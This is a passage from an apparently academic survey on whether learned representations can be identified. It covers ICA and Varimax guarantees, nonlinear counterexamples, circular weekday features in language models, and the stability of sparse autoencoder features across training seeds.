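Han and Zhang's result concerns the rotation with the highest score, which no known algorithm is guaranteed to find. Bing and colleagues prove a guarantee for the axes that their algorithm, deflation Varimax, actually returns. It searches for the axes one at a time. If it starts from a good point and n is well above K² log n, the error of each axis is of the order of √(K log n / n), plus terms for the noise. With 50 axes and 50,000 images, the first term is about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, if the unknown constant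 is 1.

Older one-at-a-time methods look for each new axis only among the directions perpendicular to the axes already found. An error in the first axis therefore affects all the others, and Bing and colleagues warn that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of axes. Their search avoids this by making the axes perpendicular only at the end. An analyst who wants only a few axes can also stop early.

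The starting point matters because the search can stall at an equal blend of several factors, as FastICA did at 45 degrees. For random starts, Bing and colleagues' guarantee holds only when n is far larger than a power of K between the fifth and the thirteenth, depending on how small a chance of failure the analyst accepts. For K = 50, even the fifth power is about 312 million. They consider this a worst case, since random starts work well in practice, and they propose computing a start from the data's fourth moments.

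### Structure in pure noise

Statisticians met a similar problem in projection pursuit, which searches high-dimensional data for the one- or two-dimensional views that look least Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) proves that if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal to one another, most one-dimensional projections look Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. Finding an informative view therefore takes a search, but a search can also find views that look non-Gaussian in pure noise.

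In *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, Montanari and Zhou (2024) study a cloud of Gaussian noise. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 that every projection eventually looks Gaussian if the number of points grows faster than the number of dimensions. If the two grow in proportion, a typical projection still looks Gaussian, but exceptional ones do not. Montanari and Zhou describe a class of efficient algorithms that find some of these exceptions.

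One of their examples is a linear classifier trained on random labels. A coin toss assigns each of 900 noise points in 512 dimensions to one of two groups. Some direction almost certainly puts the two groups on opposite sides of the centre, because this is possible for up to about two points per dimension. With fewer points, there is also an empty gap between the groups. A histogram along that direction would show two separate clusters, as it would for a balanced concept.

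Diaconis and Freedman's result requires many more points than the number of dimensions K, whereas Varimax needs more than K² points because its criterion uses the fourth power. Pointing an axis at one image changes only one bar of the histogram by 1/n but raises the kurtosis by K²/n. For sample sizes between K and K², noise can therefore contain directions whose histograms look Gaussian even though their kurtosis is high. This is another reason to follow Hyvärinen and Oja's advice to replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. The logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine grows roughly in proportion to the coordinate, so one image changes its average by only about √K/n. None of these papers proves that ICA with such a function needs only slightly more than K images, but the comparison suggests that the K² threshold comes largely from the criterion.

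Zhao and colleagues' test for preferred directions accounts for overfitting, because they also rotated each scrambled cloud to its highest Varimax score. The original cloud of photographs therefore had to score higher than noise that had been optimized in the same way. Its higher score makes it credible that some preferred direction exists, but doesn't show that each of the 512 axes is one.

### An identifiable model that nobody can identify

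More data cannot correct a wrong model. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show that some identifiability theorems become useless in practice when their assumptions are only slightly wrong.

Their counterexample applies a spiral map, of the kind Klindt and colleagues used as a test case, to two Gaussian factors. The spiral leaves the Gaussian distribution exactly as it was, so no one could tell from the data whether the spiral or the identity map, which moves no points, had produced them.

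Suppose that the mixing must be piecewise linear, as it is in a ReLU network. An existing theorem shows that piecewise linear mixtures of Gaussian factors are identifiable up to a linear map. But a piecewise linear function with enough pieces can approximate the spiral as closely as we like, and the data it produces then have almost the same Gaussian distribution as data from the identity map. The theorem guarantees that the two distributions differ, but not that the difference is large enough to detect.

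Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this with a variational autoencoder made of ReLU layers. They started its decoder at the true piecewise linear mixing and its encoder at the exact inverse, but training moved the network from this correct solution to a simple rotation of the data. The difference between the distributions was too small to outweigh the network's tendency to learn simple functions.

They trace the problem to the class of functions the theorem allows. If these functions can approximate every continuous one-to-one function, they can also approximate the spurious solutions the theorem was supposed to exclude. Linear functions can't approximate a spiral, so Comon's theorem doesn't have this particular problem.

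### Mixing that almost preserves distances

Buchholz and Schölkopf then prove a positive result for functions that are close to local isometries. A local isometry preserves lengths and angles over small distances, but it may still bend the space, as when a sheet of paper is rolled into a tube. The spiral isn't close to a local isometry unless it turns very slowly, because neighbouring rings turn by different amounts and shear the space between them.

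Θ measures how far a mixing function is from a local isometry. It is the average difference between the matrix of derivatives at each point and the nearest rotation, taken over both the function and its inverse, and it is zero for an exact local isometry. The nearest rotation may differ from point to point, but these small deviations cannot add up to a large one across the whole space. This follows from a theorem in the mathematics of elastic materials, which states that a map between spaces of equal dimension that is nearly a rotation around every point is nearly one single rotation everywhere, apart from a shift.

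Their recovery procedure has two steps. Among all the models that could have produced the data, choose the one whose mixing is closest to a local isometry. This recovers the factors up to a rotation and a small nonlinear error. Then whiten the result and apply ICA. If the factors are independent and clearly non-Gaussian and Θ is small enough, the average correlation between the recovered coordinates and their factors is at least

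1 − CΘ²,

where C does not depend on the mixing function. Buchholz and Schölkopf say themselves that the first step is hard to carry out in practice.

The second step is useful on its own, because it covers embeddings that are almost linear in the factors:

e = Dz + ηh(z),

where h is nonlinear and η is small. ICA then finds axes that are off by an angle proportional to η, and the average correlation is at least 1 − C′η² for another constant C′. The square comes from geometry, since the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2. It makes the error look smaller than it is. An axis that is off by 0.1 radians has a correlation of 0.995 with its own factor, but it can still have a correlation of 0.1 with another one.

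In the case of darkness and roundness, suppose that the whitened embedding is e₁ = z₁ and e₂ = z₂ + ηh(z₁), where h is a cubic curve that is uncorrelated with z₁ and has variance one. Maximising the kurtosis tilts the darkness axis by about

η E[z₁³h(z₁)] / κ₁

radians. If darkness has a Laplace distribution, this is 2.45η. With η = 0.02, the nonlinear part contributes only 0.04% of the variance of e₂, but the axis tilts by 2.8 degrees. The excess kurtosis κ₁ is in the denominator, so for a given value of the average E[z₁³h(z₁)], a factor with half the excess kurtosis has its axis tilted twice as far.

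The result guarantees that the search has a stopping point close to each true axis, but it doesn't rule out other stopping points. Buchholz and Schölkopf also assume that the factors are exactly independent and ignore sampling error, so their theorem covers only one of the violations likely in embeddings.

### Equal predictions and unlike embeddings

Linear identifiability is the result that two models with exactly equal predictions have embeddings related by a linear map. Nielsen and colleagues show that it can fail badly when the predictions are only almost equal.

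Suppose a classifier has two-dimensional embeddings, and its label vectors lie at different points on a circle of radius ρ centered at the origin. Each image's embedding is closest in direction to the vector of its correct label. To build the second model, we shuffle the label vectors around the circle and move each image's embedding along with its label, keeping the angle between them the same. If the cats were between the dogs and the horses in the first model, they might be between the trucks and the ships in the second. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

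The two models give different probabilities to the wrong labels, because an image's neighbours on the circle get the largest share of the probability not given to the correct label. But as ρ grows, the probability that each model gives to the correct label approaches 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, weights each label by its probability, so the wrong labels then barely affect it. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related the embeddings perfectly, stayed at 0.001 or below. Two classifiers can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have unrelated embeddings.

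Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings was only 0.55. The divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The experiment therefore shows that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar embeddings. Only the simulation shows that embeddings can differ even when predictions are nearly identical.

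To rule out such cases, Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that gives improbable labels full weight. It uses log-probabilities, which still differ greatly between two wrong labels when both probabilities are tiny. Roughly, they rescale each label's log-probabilities to the same spread in both models, measure how much the difference between the models varies from image to image, and take the largest value over the labels. To compare the label vectors, they do a similar calculation for the images. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 for every ρ.

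If the distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, then the dissimilarity of the embeddings, after each model's label vectors have put them in comparable coordinates, is at most

2Mε.

The dissimilarity is zero when a rotation and a rescaling of the coordinates relate the two sets. An upper bound on it is useful only if it is no greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions but less than 0.001 in 512. For the CIFAR-10 models, the distance was about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2, too large to rule anything out.

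Trained networks may do better than the bound suggests. On an artificial classification task, Nielsen and colleagues varied layer width from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks were closer to one another in this distance and had more similar embeddings. So large networks may be less likely to learn the shuffled models, even though such models exist.

### How an error passes through whitening and ICA

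Suppose that two training runs do give embeddings that a linear map relates, up to an error of at most ε for any image. Nelson and colleagues prove that after whitening and ICA, the two sets of coordinates agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most

c₁ε + c₂ε²,

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on ε. Halving a small error in the embeddings thus roughly halves the bound on the error in the final coordinates.

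The constants can be very large. Whitening magnifies errors in directions where the embeddings barely vary, and Nelson and colleagues' factor for this step is

(1 + a²/λ) / √λ,

where λ is the smallest variance in any direction and a is the greatest length of an embedding. In 512 dimensions with a variance of one in every direction, a² is at least 512, so the factor is at least 513. An error of 0.1, less than half a percent of an embedding's typical length, could then grow to 51 according to the bound, which is more than the distance between two typical embeddings pointing in opposite directions. This is a worst case, and actual errors may do much less harm. But it does suggest discarding directions with very little variance before whitening.

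The factor for the ICA step depends on how sharply the score falls as the axes turn away from their best position. If the peak is nearly flat, a small change in the embeddings can move it far. For Varimax with two factors, the sharpness is proportional to κ₁ + κ₂, so small changes again affect nearly Gaussian factors the most.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the ICA score has a sharp peak, which stays sharp under any small disturbance of the data and is unique up to the order and sign of the axes. They don't assume that the factors are independent, so their result is about consistency between runs, and every run could find the same wrong axes.

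They also prove where a small ε might come from. If two networks have identical outputs, and the layers after the embedding stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then under some further conditions a rotation and a shift relate the embeddings with an error of at most

c√(2L + L²)

times the diameter of the cloud. In three dimensions c is about 18.8. If L is 0.01, the bound is 2.7 times the diameter and therefore useless. It drops below one diameter only when L is below about 0.0014. The guarantee weakens gradually on paper, but it starts to have content only when the later layers preserve distances almost perfectly.

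### When a small error can turn the axes

Whether a guarantee survives small errors depends on how much worse the wrong answers fit. For two factors with variance one and excess kurtosis κ, the Varimax score is 4 + 2κ on the true axes and 4 + κ at 45 degrees. Laplace factors have κ = 3, so errors would have to change the difference between these scores by more than 3 before the 45-degree axes scored higher. Smaller errors can tilt the estimated axes, but not by the full 45 degrees. Factors with κ = 0.01 still satisfy every premise of Comon's theorem, but an error of just over 0.01 is enough to make the 45-degree axes score higher. Non-Gaussianity is a yes-or-no condition in the theorem, but an analyst needs to know how non-Gaussian the factors are.

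In the counterexamples, wrong answers can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the right one. With more linear pieces, the imitation spiral produces data as close as we like to the identity map's. Longer label vectors likewise bring the shuffled classifiers' predictions closer together. Pairwise mean independence has a similar weakness if the analyst relies on fourth-order cumulants, since these determine the axes only if the factors' excess kurtoses all differ. Values of 3 and 3.01 meet that condition, but we couldn't distinguish them with any realistic sample.

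Correlated factors can cause the same fragility. When a shared cause such as Halloween influenced both darkness and roundness, and all the influences were Laplace, the kurtosis was the same in every direction. If the shared cause has slightly higher excess kurtosis than the two separate influences, Varimax returns the blends "dark and round" and "darker than it is round". If its excess kurtosis is slightly lower, the best axes turn by 45 degrees and each lies only 15 degrees from its factor. A few extra Halloween photographs could switch the result from one to the other.

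## When concepts are not single linear axes

The errors considered so far were small departures from e = Dz. The equation itself assumes that the embedding is a linear function of the factors, that each factor has one axis of its own, and that there are no more factors than coordinates. If one of these assumptions is badly wrong, a larger sample won't help, because no rotation is correct. Something weaker may still be identifiable, though, such as a plane or a set of directions that are not perpendicular.

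### Independent coordinates that are wrong

Suppose that darkness z₁ and roundness z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An analyst who doesn't trust linearity looks for any two functions of the embedding, however curved, that are independent of each other. The factors qualify, but so does the following pair. Let s = z₁ + z₂ be the total, and let

g = z₂/s if s ≤ 1, and g = (1 − z₁)/(2 − s) if s > 1.

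For a given total s, roundness is uniform over the values it can take, and g measures how far along that range it lies. So g is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever s is, which makes g and s independent. Replacing s with its cumulative probability, which is s²/2 for s ≤ 1, makes it uniform too. An image with z = (0.2, 0.6) then has the coordinates (0.32, 0.75). The two new coordinates have exactly the same joint distribution as darkness and roundness, but each depends on both.

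The recipe works for any two variables x₁ and x₂ with a continuous distribution. Define

g(a, b) = P(x₂ < b | x₁ = a),

the probability that x₂ lies below b when x₁ equals a. Then g(x₁, x₂) is independent of x₁. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this construction to Darmois in 1952, and a more general version to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Because we could start from almost any smooth function of the embedding in place of x₁, almost any such function can pass for an independent component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd. Assuming non-Gaussian factors doesn't help, since we can stretch the wrong coordinates to have any distribution we like.

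Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for any number of independent factors above one in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere. One such function stretches each factor until it is Gaussian, rotates the resulting round cloud, and undoes the stretching. Comon's theorem doesn't exclude such functions, because it covers only linear mixing and the stretching isn't linear.

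Two different worlds can therefore produce the same images, one with the factors z and one with the factors f(z). A method that uses only the images must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues accept that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method could exploit. They ask researchers to state what structure they rely on. Their experiment suggests that the success of existing methods depended on luck. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods, seven image collections and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the extra loss terms seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

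### Time and auxiliary variables

The construction treats the images as unordered. Suppose instead that they are frames of a video in which darkness stays constant from one frame to the next while roundness is drawn afresh. Darkness in one frame is then independent of roundness in the next. But the total s in one frame helps to predict the share g in the next, because a high total suggests a dark scene, where g tends to be lower. An analyst can therefore reject these false coordinates by checking pairs of frames.

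Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the general result, which Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017. The factors are identifiable up to their order and an increasing or decreasing transformation of each if they are independent of one another at every time lag, depend strongly enough on their own past, and are sufficiently non-Gaussian in a technical sense.

The world of the first LeJEPA theorem shows why time alone isn't enough. Its factors are Gaussian and all drift at the same rate, so rotated factors are also independent at every lag. If two factors had different correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ between successive views, a rotation by θ would give the first output in one view and the second output in the next a covariance of

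(ρ₂ − ρ₁) sin θ cos θ.

Different rates of drift would thus fix the axes just as unequal variances do in PCA. Hyvärinen and colleagues think it unrealistic in many cases to require every factor to drift at a different rate.

Another remedy is an auxiliary variable, something we observe alongside each image that changes the distributions of the factors. It could be the country where someone took the photograph, or the segment of a long recording. Suppose that in group τ the density of factor i is proportional to

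b_i(z_i) exp(λ_τi q_i(z_i)),

where only the number λ_τi changes between groups. The log-density of an image x contains a complicated term from the unknown nonlinear mixing, which describes how the mixing stretches volumes. That term is the same in every group. Subtracting the log-density in group 0 removes it:

log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σ_i (λ_τi − λ_0i) q_i(z_i) + constant.

The proof of linear identifiability for classifiers used the same trick, dividing by the probability of a reference output. If there are more groups than factors, and the groups vary enough, these equations determine the q_i(z_i) up to a linear map. If the q_i(z_i) are also independent over the whole collection, linear ICA can then separate them.

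This takes at least 513 groups for 512 factors, and it may not fully recover each factor. If the groups differ only in how much darkness varies around its average, q_i is a square, so unusually dark and unusually bright images get the same coordinate.

*Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings* reports a preliminary test on text, with emotion labels as the auxiliary variable. Embeddings from separate training runs matched up to a linear map. The method's theory guarantees only this level of agreement, so the axes remained undetermined.

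### Identifying only chosen concepts

In these results, the number of groups grows with the number of factors, even though most of those factors may not interest anyone. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only a few chosen concepts. They assume that each image comes from a hidden vector Z through an unknown, possibly very nonlinear function. The coordinates of Z need not be independent.

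A simple concept is a vector a, and all images that show it to the same degree b satisfy a·Z = b, where Z is an image's position in the hidden space. For example, equally dark images lie on a flat slice through that space, and darker images lie on a parallel slice. A compound concept such as "small and dark red" is a matrix A whose rows are several such vectors, and its images satisfy AZ = b, where b is now a vector with one value per row. Both kinds of slice are affine subspaces.

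The extra information comes from filtered collections of images, which Rajendran and colleagues call environments. Someone takes a base collection and keeps images that seem to have the right degree of a concept, with Gaussian errors of judgement. An image's chance of being kept is proportional to

exp(−(a·Z − b)²/(2σ²)).

For example, take the base collection and three filtered ones: fairly dark images, fairly round images, and images that are both very dark and very round. The log-ratio of an image's density in the first filtered collection to its density in the base collection reveals (z₁ − b₁)², which tells us how far the image's darkness is from the target, but not on which side. The second collection does the same for roundness. If we add these two log-ratios and subtract the third, the squares z₁² and z₂² cancel, leaving a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ that generally determines which side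 of each target the image is on.

For n simple concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 2 collections, including the base collection, and that number is usually enough to identify the concepts up to order, scale and a shift. The collections must differ in which concepts they filter on and in the target values. For any two concepts, some collection must filter on the first but not the second. With five concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions, seven collections are typically enough, whereas most earlier guarantees would require about 1,000.

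Correlated concepts can still be identified, because the base collection can have any distribution. Darkness and roundness, for example, could have a correlation of 0.9. But someone has to filter the data, and the theorem recovers whatever the filters acted on. If every filter selected for "dark and round" as one property, the theorem would recover that blend as the concept. Rajendran and colleagues also point out that nothing outside the span of the chosen concepts can be identified, since no collection varies it.

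In simulations with four concepts in eight hidden dimensions and a nonlinear mixing, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of 0.87 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also adapted their framework to steer a language model towards truthful answers. This raised the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing steering method. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because they assumed that the model already represented truth linearly.

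### DSReg and the footprints of factors

LeJEPA recovers Gaussian factors up to a rotation, and no analysis of the embeddings' distribution can find that rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) finds it by going back to the images and using differences in which pixels the factors affect. A factor's footprint is the set of pixels that it affects in more than a negligible share of images. The paper's main condition, structural diversity, is that no two factors have the same footprint.

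In an image with four pixels, suppose two show the background and two show an object. Lighting affects all four pixels, and the object's reflectance affects only its own two, for a total of six effects. If the brightness of an object pixel is lighting multiplied by reflectance, any rotation that mixes the two factors gives two axes that each affect all four pixels, for a total of eight. The true axes therefore have the fewest effects, and DSReg searches for the rotation that minimises this count.

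A second condition, functional no-cancellation, excludes cases in which effects cancel. Suppose that lighting and reflectance were added in the object pixels. If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, one would measure their sum and the other their difference, which would have no effect on the object pixels. The turned axes would again have six effects, the same number as the true axes. The factors must therefore combine nonlinearly where their footprints overlap. Under both conditions, Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest effects recovers every factor up to order and sign.

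The footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as in this example. This condition is much weaker than the disjoint mechanisms that Leemann and colleagues required. But DSReg is stricter in that it considers only rotations of whitened embeddings, so the factors must be uncorrelated. It therefore couldn't separate darkness from roundness in the collection of jack-o'-lanterns.

Footprints can also coincide more easily than the condition suggests, because a concept's footprint includes every pixel it affects in any image. If an object can appear anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions each affect almost every pixel in some image. The theorem then doesn't apply to that pair, though the practical algorithm might still separate them. The algorithm estimates how each pixel responds to small changes in the embedding around a sample of images, and minimises the average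 total size of these responses, which can differ even when the footprints are the same.

Zheng and colleagues tested DSReg on simulated factors with nested footprints, and it recovered them almost perfectly. PCA, Varimax and FastICA left the factors mixed, as they must when the embeddings are Gaussian. When two factors had identical footprints, DSReg found the plane they shared but not the axes within it. With encoders trained on rendered images, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted to the true factors. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, so we don't know how often factors in real photographs have distinct footprints.

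### A concept that fills a plane

Even if every embedding is linear in some set of hidden numbers, a single concept may need several of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when it does. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either independent of each other or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

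To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They then altered these circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which gave evidence that the models use them to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

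Suppose that the seven days are equally common and equally spaced on a circle. After whitening, the coordinates of day k are

w₁ = √2 cos(2πk/7) and w₂ = √2 sin(2πk/7).

The two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane. The Varimax score is therefore the same at every angle, and FastICA stops at its random starting direction, as it did for the coin-toss cloud. No rotation makes the coordinates independent, since their cross-cumulant is always −0.5.

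Unlike the coin-toss cloud, this one changes when we rotate it by, say, 10 degrees, so a more elaborate statistic than kurtosis could detect its orientation. But a rotation by one seventh of a turn moves each day to the next day's position and leaves the cloud unchanged. If an axis through Monday scored best on some criterion, an axis through any other day would score equally well, so at least seven axes would tie for best even with unlimited data.

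The plane is still identifiable if the weekday is independent of everything else in the embedding. If sentiment has nonzero excess kurtosis, for example, rotating its axis towards either weekday coordinate makes the outputs dependent, by the same cumulant formulas that applied to darkness and roundness. The data therefore fix the sentiment axis and the weekday plane. Only the angle within that plane is arbitrary, so it would be a mistake to give separate names to the two coordinates that a rotation method returns there.

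Real weekdays are not perfectly regular. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the angles between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B range from 44 to 60 degrees. Some days are also more common than others in text. These irregularities may make one pair of axes score best, and the method would then return the same pair in every run. It would do so because of accidental differences in word frequency and spacing, not because of what a weekday is.

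### A ring or seven spokes

The model may use the whole circle or only seven points on it. If it uses the whole circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in phrases such as "early morning", which shifted the embedding towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues examined the question more closely and favour seven separate states.

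They first pushed the embedding around the circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the effect near the end of the network. The later embeddings and the predicted next words changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. When they pushed the embedding near the end of the network instead, the predictions changed more smoothly. This probably explains why a continuous ring appeared in an earlier study that intervened there.

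Next, they looked for anything that fills the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times shifted the embedding in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the embedding halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. In sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the embedding moved inwards along the line of one day rather than around the circle to the other.

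Gupta and colleagues also took about 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. After subtracting the shift that each context gives equally to all seven days, they found seven separate clusters. Before the subtraction, the embeddings had seemed to fill the gaps between them.

The low sensitivity near each weekday is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the effect comes from the vocabulary having a separate token for each of the seven weekdays. Weekdays are also the concept most likely to be discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for colour, age and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the embedding along these arrangements, the model's answers changed smoothly.

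If the weekdays are arranged as seven spokes, we might count each weekday as a concept with its own direction. That would put seven concepts in a plane, which has only two perpendicular axes.

### More factors than coordinates

Suppose that K factors share an embedding with p coordinates, and K is greater than p. The model is still e = Dz, but D now has more columns than rows. Rotating the embedding still leaves only p axes, so it can't give every factor its own. Knowing D is also no longer enough to find z, so finding the factors' directions and recovering their values become separate problems. With three factors in two dimensions, for example, each embedding is compatible with a line of values of z.

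Statistical independence between factors can solve the first problem. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) searches for the matrix ddᵀ of each column d of D instead of the column itself. The method requires these matrices to be linearly independent. For an embedding with p coordinates, they lie in the space of symmetric p × p matrices, which has p(p + 1)/2 dimensions, so the method can handle at most that many factors. The limit is 3 factors for 2 coordinates and 131,328 for 512.

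One Gaussian factor does not prevent identification in ordinary ICA, but the same matrices show that it can here. Suppose that three factors in a plane move the embedding along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third contains some Gaussian noise g with variance one, and a fourth factor h, along (1, −1), is purely Gaussian with variance one. Together, g and h add (g + h, g − h) to the embedding. These two sums are independent Gaussians with variance 2, by the same rotational symmetry that makes two Gaussian factors unidentifiable in ordinary ICA. The data would therefore have the same distribution if there were no fourth factor and the first two factors contained the noise instead of the third.

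In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) determine exactly when the directions are identifiable. Their proof uses spaces of matrices of the form ddᵀ, where d is a direction. The example is ambiguous because the matrix for (1, −1) is a weighted sum of the matrices for the other three directions.

Identifying the factors requires another assumption, usually that each embedding involves only a few of them. In sparse dictionary learning, the assumption is that at most k of the K factors are nonzero in each embedding. If k = 1, the embeddings lie on K lines through the centre, so we can find the factors by looking for those lines. This case suits the weekdays, which are mutually exclusive and therefore far from independent.

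For larger k, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that the directions and the factors are both identifiable, up to order and scale, if two different k-sparse vectors z never give the same embedding. This is equivalent to requiring that every 2k columns of D be linearly independent. The theorem also needs enough suitable samples, and

k × C(K, k)²

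of them suffice, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors out of K. For seven weekdays and k = 1, that is 49 embeddings. For an SAE with 16,384 directions, 64 of them active at a time, it is about 10³⁶³. Fewer samples may well be enough, but the guarantee has no practical value at that size.

Practical algorithms usually need the directions to be well separated too. The coherence μ of a set of directions is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. If we know the directions and at most k are active, classical results guarantee that standard algorithms find the right ones when

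μ < 1/(2k − 1).

With k = 2, the limit on the absolute cosine between any two directions is 1/3, so every pair must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. With k = 64, the limit is 0.008. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, any set of 16,384 directions contains a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, so no SAE of that size can meet the condition for k = 64. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so SAEs may still find many correct directions, but this theorem can't explain why they would.

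Bhalla and colleagues use the same inequality to ask when an SAE captures a curved concept, with k now the dimension of the subspace containing the curve. If k of the SAE's directions span that subspace, μ is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small, then an ideal sparse decoder represents the whole curve with those k directions. The seven weekday directions would violate the bound on μ, which is 1/3 for a plane, because neighbours on a regular circle of seven have a cosine of 0.62. Even when the theorem applies, it concerns the subspace rather than the particular directions, since another pair of well-separated directions in the same plane would work equally well.

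### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

If training had singled out one set of directions, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of features occurred in just one SAE. Some of the unshared features had good explanations, so one SAE can miss features that a person would find meaningful.

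Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, which would make them a failure of estimation. But the loss might also have several equally good solutions, in which case the directions are not identifiable. Bhalla and colleagues propose this second explanation for curved concepts. An SAE can cover a circle with a few directions that span its plane or with many local ones, each active on a short arc, and the arcs can begin anywhere.

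Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the most detailed evidence. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated, for each feature, the probability that an SAE trained with another seed has a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own is at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

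The proportions depend strongly on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Of the methods in the table, TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, ReLU with an L1 penalty discourages activity through the loss, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
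|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

TopK SAEs with more active features were less stable, as we would expect from the conditions above, which all become stricter as k grows. The ReLU SAEs were far more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training also made features more stable, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

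The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Deleting unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

To test whether a shared plane could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 8 of them active at a time. Eighty of the directions were spread over the whole space and 20 lay in one plane. The 20 violate the condition for unique sparse coding, which requires any 16 directions to be linearly independent, because any three directions in a plane are dependent. SAEs trained from different seeds agreed almost perfectly on the 80 and matched the true directions. They recovered any given direction in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they tended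 to agree on the region those directions occupy.

In GPT-2 the evidence is less direct. The unstable features of one SAE occupied much the same subspace as those of another, which pure noise would not explain. But that subspace had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, about 60% of the full space. It may contain many separate planes like the one for weekdays, but the experiments don't show this. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may have other causes.

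Agreement between seeds also provides a check that automated explanations lack. SAEs trained on a model with random weights could get high interpretability scores, as in Heap and colleagues' study, but most of their features did not reappear across seeds. Still, a feature that appears in every run is only statistically identifiable. All 96 SAEs were trained on the same activations, in the same order and with the same loss, so they could share a mistake.

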